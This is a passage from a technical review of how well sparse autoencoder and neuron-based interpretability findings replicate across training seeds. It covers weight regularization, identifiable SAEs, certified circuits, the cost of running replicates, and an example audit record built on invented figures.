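Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, added a penalty on the squared size of the SAE's weights. In TopK SAEs on Pythia 70M, the share of live latents that passed a strict matching test across three seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%.

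Much of this improvement comes from having fewer latents. With $k = 40$, the penalty left 1,699 of 16,384 latents alive, so only about 600 latents were shared, up from at most about 330. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that a smaller SAE without the penalty would learn largely the same latents, but they did not test this.

They also tested steering, which means adding a latent's direction to the activations while the model writes. The text moved towards the described concept in 6.3% of attempts without the penalty and 13.0% with it. But the 13.0% covers only the 185 of 300 latents sampled from the penalised SAE that had a valid description. Counting the rest as failures would reduce the rate to 8%.

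#### Identifiable SAEs

A model is identifiable if different training runs must arrive at nearly the same solution. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) proves that even a perfectly stable dictionary doesn't guarantee stable activations. In the earlier example of three latents in a plane, the directions at 0°, 120° and 240° add up to zero, so raising all three activations by the same amount leaves the reconstruction unchanged.

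Nelson and colleagues changed the TopK SAE in three steps. They allowed negative activations, added a penalty on overlap between directions that are likely to be active together, and replaced the encoder with one that refines its answer in several steps. The results on Pythia 160M were mixed:

| SAE | Similarity of directions | Overlap of active latents | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.81 | 0.40 | 0.166 |
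| with negative activations | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.177 |
| with the overlap penalty as well | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.179 |
| with the multistep encoder as well | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.148 |

The overlap in the third column is the number of latents active in both SAEs divided by the number active in either. When each SAE has 40 active latents per token, an overlap of 0.40 means they share about 23, and 0.63 means they share about 31. Most of the gain therefore came from the simplest change. The multistep encoder gave nearly perfect agreement on one kind of artificial data but made agreement worse on the real model. Nelson and colleagues attribute the worse agreement to difficulty training the encoder.

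#### Solving for the activations directly

Choi and colleagues remove the encoder. Before each update to the dictionary, their method, ConSDL, searches separately for the best sparse activations for each token. Across seeds, directions had an average similarity of 0.84 and activations had an average correlation of 0.78 over four vision and language models. Direction similarity was 1.9% higher and activation correlation 13.3% higher than for the best of six SAE types on each measure.

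One of their control experiments shows how duplicates can distort the comparison. Without a penalty on similar latents that are active together, the Pythia dictionaries had an average similarity of 0.84 instead of 0.81. But they also contained 3,191 duplicate latents, and removing them lowered the score.

ConSDL takes more computation to train than an ordinary SAE, and Choi and colleagues did not try it on models with billions of parameters. Replicates are still needed with more stable training, since any particular latent could disappear even when the average similarity is 0.84.

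#### Claims about subspaces

If dictionaries trained with different seeds learn different directions within the same subspace, a finding about the subspace can replicate even when a finding about a single latent doesn't. In the plane example, removing the whole plane has the same effect whichever dictionary someone used to find it.

To test such a claim, a researcher can take the subspace that a group of latents spans in one dictionary and measure how much of the corresponding group in another dictionary lies within it. This overlap also needs a random baseline. The unstable latents of GPT-2 have an effective size of about 475 of 768 dimensions, and a random subspace of that size would contain about 62% of any direction's squared length. Agreement on a subspace this large is weak evidence about any one concept, and a claim about five or ten dimensions would be much more informative.

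#### Certified circuits

*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different source of instability, the examples used to find a circuit. The method deletes examples at random, searches for a circuit using the rest, and repeats this many times. It includes a component if more than a share $\tau$ of the searches select it, excludes it if more than $\tau$ leave it out, and otherwise makes no decision.

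This gives a guarantee against changes to the dataset. If each example has a chance $p$ of deletion, then $r$ changed examples all disappear from a sample with probability $p^r$, and in that case the changes have no effect. They can therefore move a component's share of the votes by at most $1 - p^r$. A component that starts above $\tau$ keeps a majority as long as

$$\tau - (1 - p^r) \ge 0.5.$$

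With $\tau = 0.95$ and $p = 0.9$, the guarantee holds for up to five changes. It comes with a stated confidence level because the number of searches is finite. On language tasks with GPT-2 small, certified circuits had up to 80% fewer connections than ordinary ones and were at least as accurate.

Anani and colleagues certify circuits made of neurons or connections, but their guarantee does not cover a new SAE seed. Researchers could take a similar vote across dictionaries trained with different seeds. However, the guarantee requires a limit on how much a changed example can affect the vote, and there is no such limit for a new seed, so they would have to use the bounds for repeated runs given above.

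#### Reading the model's own neurons

Neurons don't depend on an SAE's random seed because they are part of the released model. Everyone who downloads Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct can examine the same neuron 2,760 in layer 28. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that this neuron promotes the token "John" both in text about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and in text about the Gospel writer, although these inputs look unrelated.

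In October 2026, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* proposed, as a working hypothesis, that the field had misread much of the evidence that neurons mix unrelated concepts. In November, Shone and Dunlap of Anthropic reported that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

Having one clear role per neuron doesn't make a whole computation easy to read. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep prediction loss from rising by more than 2.9%, a limit taken from an experiment in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as models grew, but the largest model still needed about 20 times as many neurons as the smallest.

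*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as steering with trained methods, but neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

Someone still has to choose and describe the neurons, and both steps can depend on the text and on the language model that writes the descriptions. Testing a finding about neurons therefore requires repeating the evaluation, but not the SAE training.

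### When replicates are worth the cost

Each run of 500 million tokens takes 12 hours, so ten replicates take five days on one GPU and 59 take about a month. Multiple GPUs can train them in parallel. To test a single finding, the auditor only has to search each dictionary for the relevant latents. This avoids matching the full dictionaries, which would add a few hours per pair for the largest ones.

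Song and colleagues recommend measuring consistency when researchers develop a new type of SAE, compare types, or train a dictionary for others to use. For a single applied study with an established type, they think it may be better to use the compute for longer training or trying more settings. They ask researchers who skip replicates to report this as a limitation.

Liu's results support training longer first, since replicates of an undertrained SAE may disagree about almost everything. But the exception for applied studies should not cover claims that a model is safe, because a longer run improves the latents from one seed but doesn't show what another seed would have found.

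Training in two stages can save much of the compute. An auditor might train three SAEs and continue to ten only if all three support the finding. A finding that holds for one seed in five would pass the first stage less than 1% of the time, while one that holds for 95% of seeds would pass 86% of the time. If all ten SAEs support the finding, the lower bound on the share of seeds for which it holds is still 0.74, provided the auditor chose this plan in advance.

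### A worked audit record

Suppose a developer reports that Pythia 160M has a direction for country names in Supreme Court citations and uses it to predict the text that follows. The record below, with invented results, shows how an auditor could test that claim.

| | Item | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Fix | Test | Choose the best latent on 200 passages. It must have a detection score of at least 0.8 on 200 new ones, and removing it must harm predictions after country names in citations more than removing any of 20 equally active latents. |
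| Fix | Configuration | Training text, 32,768 latents, training length, number format, software and GPU type. The developer sends a hash of these before receiving the seeds. |
| Fix | Evaluation | Wording of the description, scoring model, prompts and number of repeated evaluations |
| Fix | Passing standard | At least nine of ten new dictionaries |
| Vary | Seeds | The auditor supplies one for the initial weights and another for the data order of each run. |
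| Vary | Other settings | Three further runs with 65,536 latents and three on different text |
| Vary | Baselines | Ten SAEs with random directions, and ten ordinary SAEs on a copy of Pythia with random weights |
| Report | Main result | Nine of ten passed, with a lower bound of 0.61. |
| Report | Baseline results | No SAE with random directions reached the detection score. Two of the ten on the random copy did, with an upper bound of 0.51. |
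| Report | Everything else | Scores from every run, including failures, the spread between repeated evaluations, and the trained weights with checksums |

The baselines use only the detection part of the test, because a model with random weights makes no useful predictions to degrade. With these results, the auditor could report with 95% confidence that at least 61% of seeds would support the finding under this configuration. There are too few runs with other settings for a useful bound, so the record should list their results individually.

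The failed run's latents also need to be tested in combination. If several of them together pass the test, that dictionary has split the concept, which would weaken the claim that the model has a single direction for it. If no combination passes, the SAE may have missed the direction.
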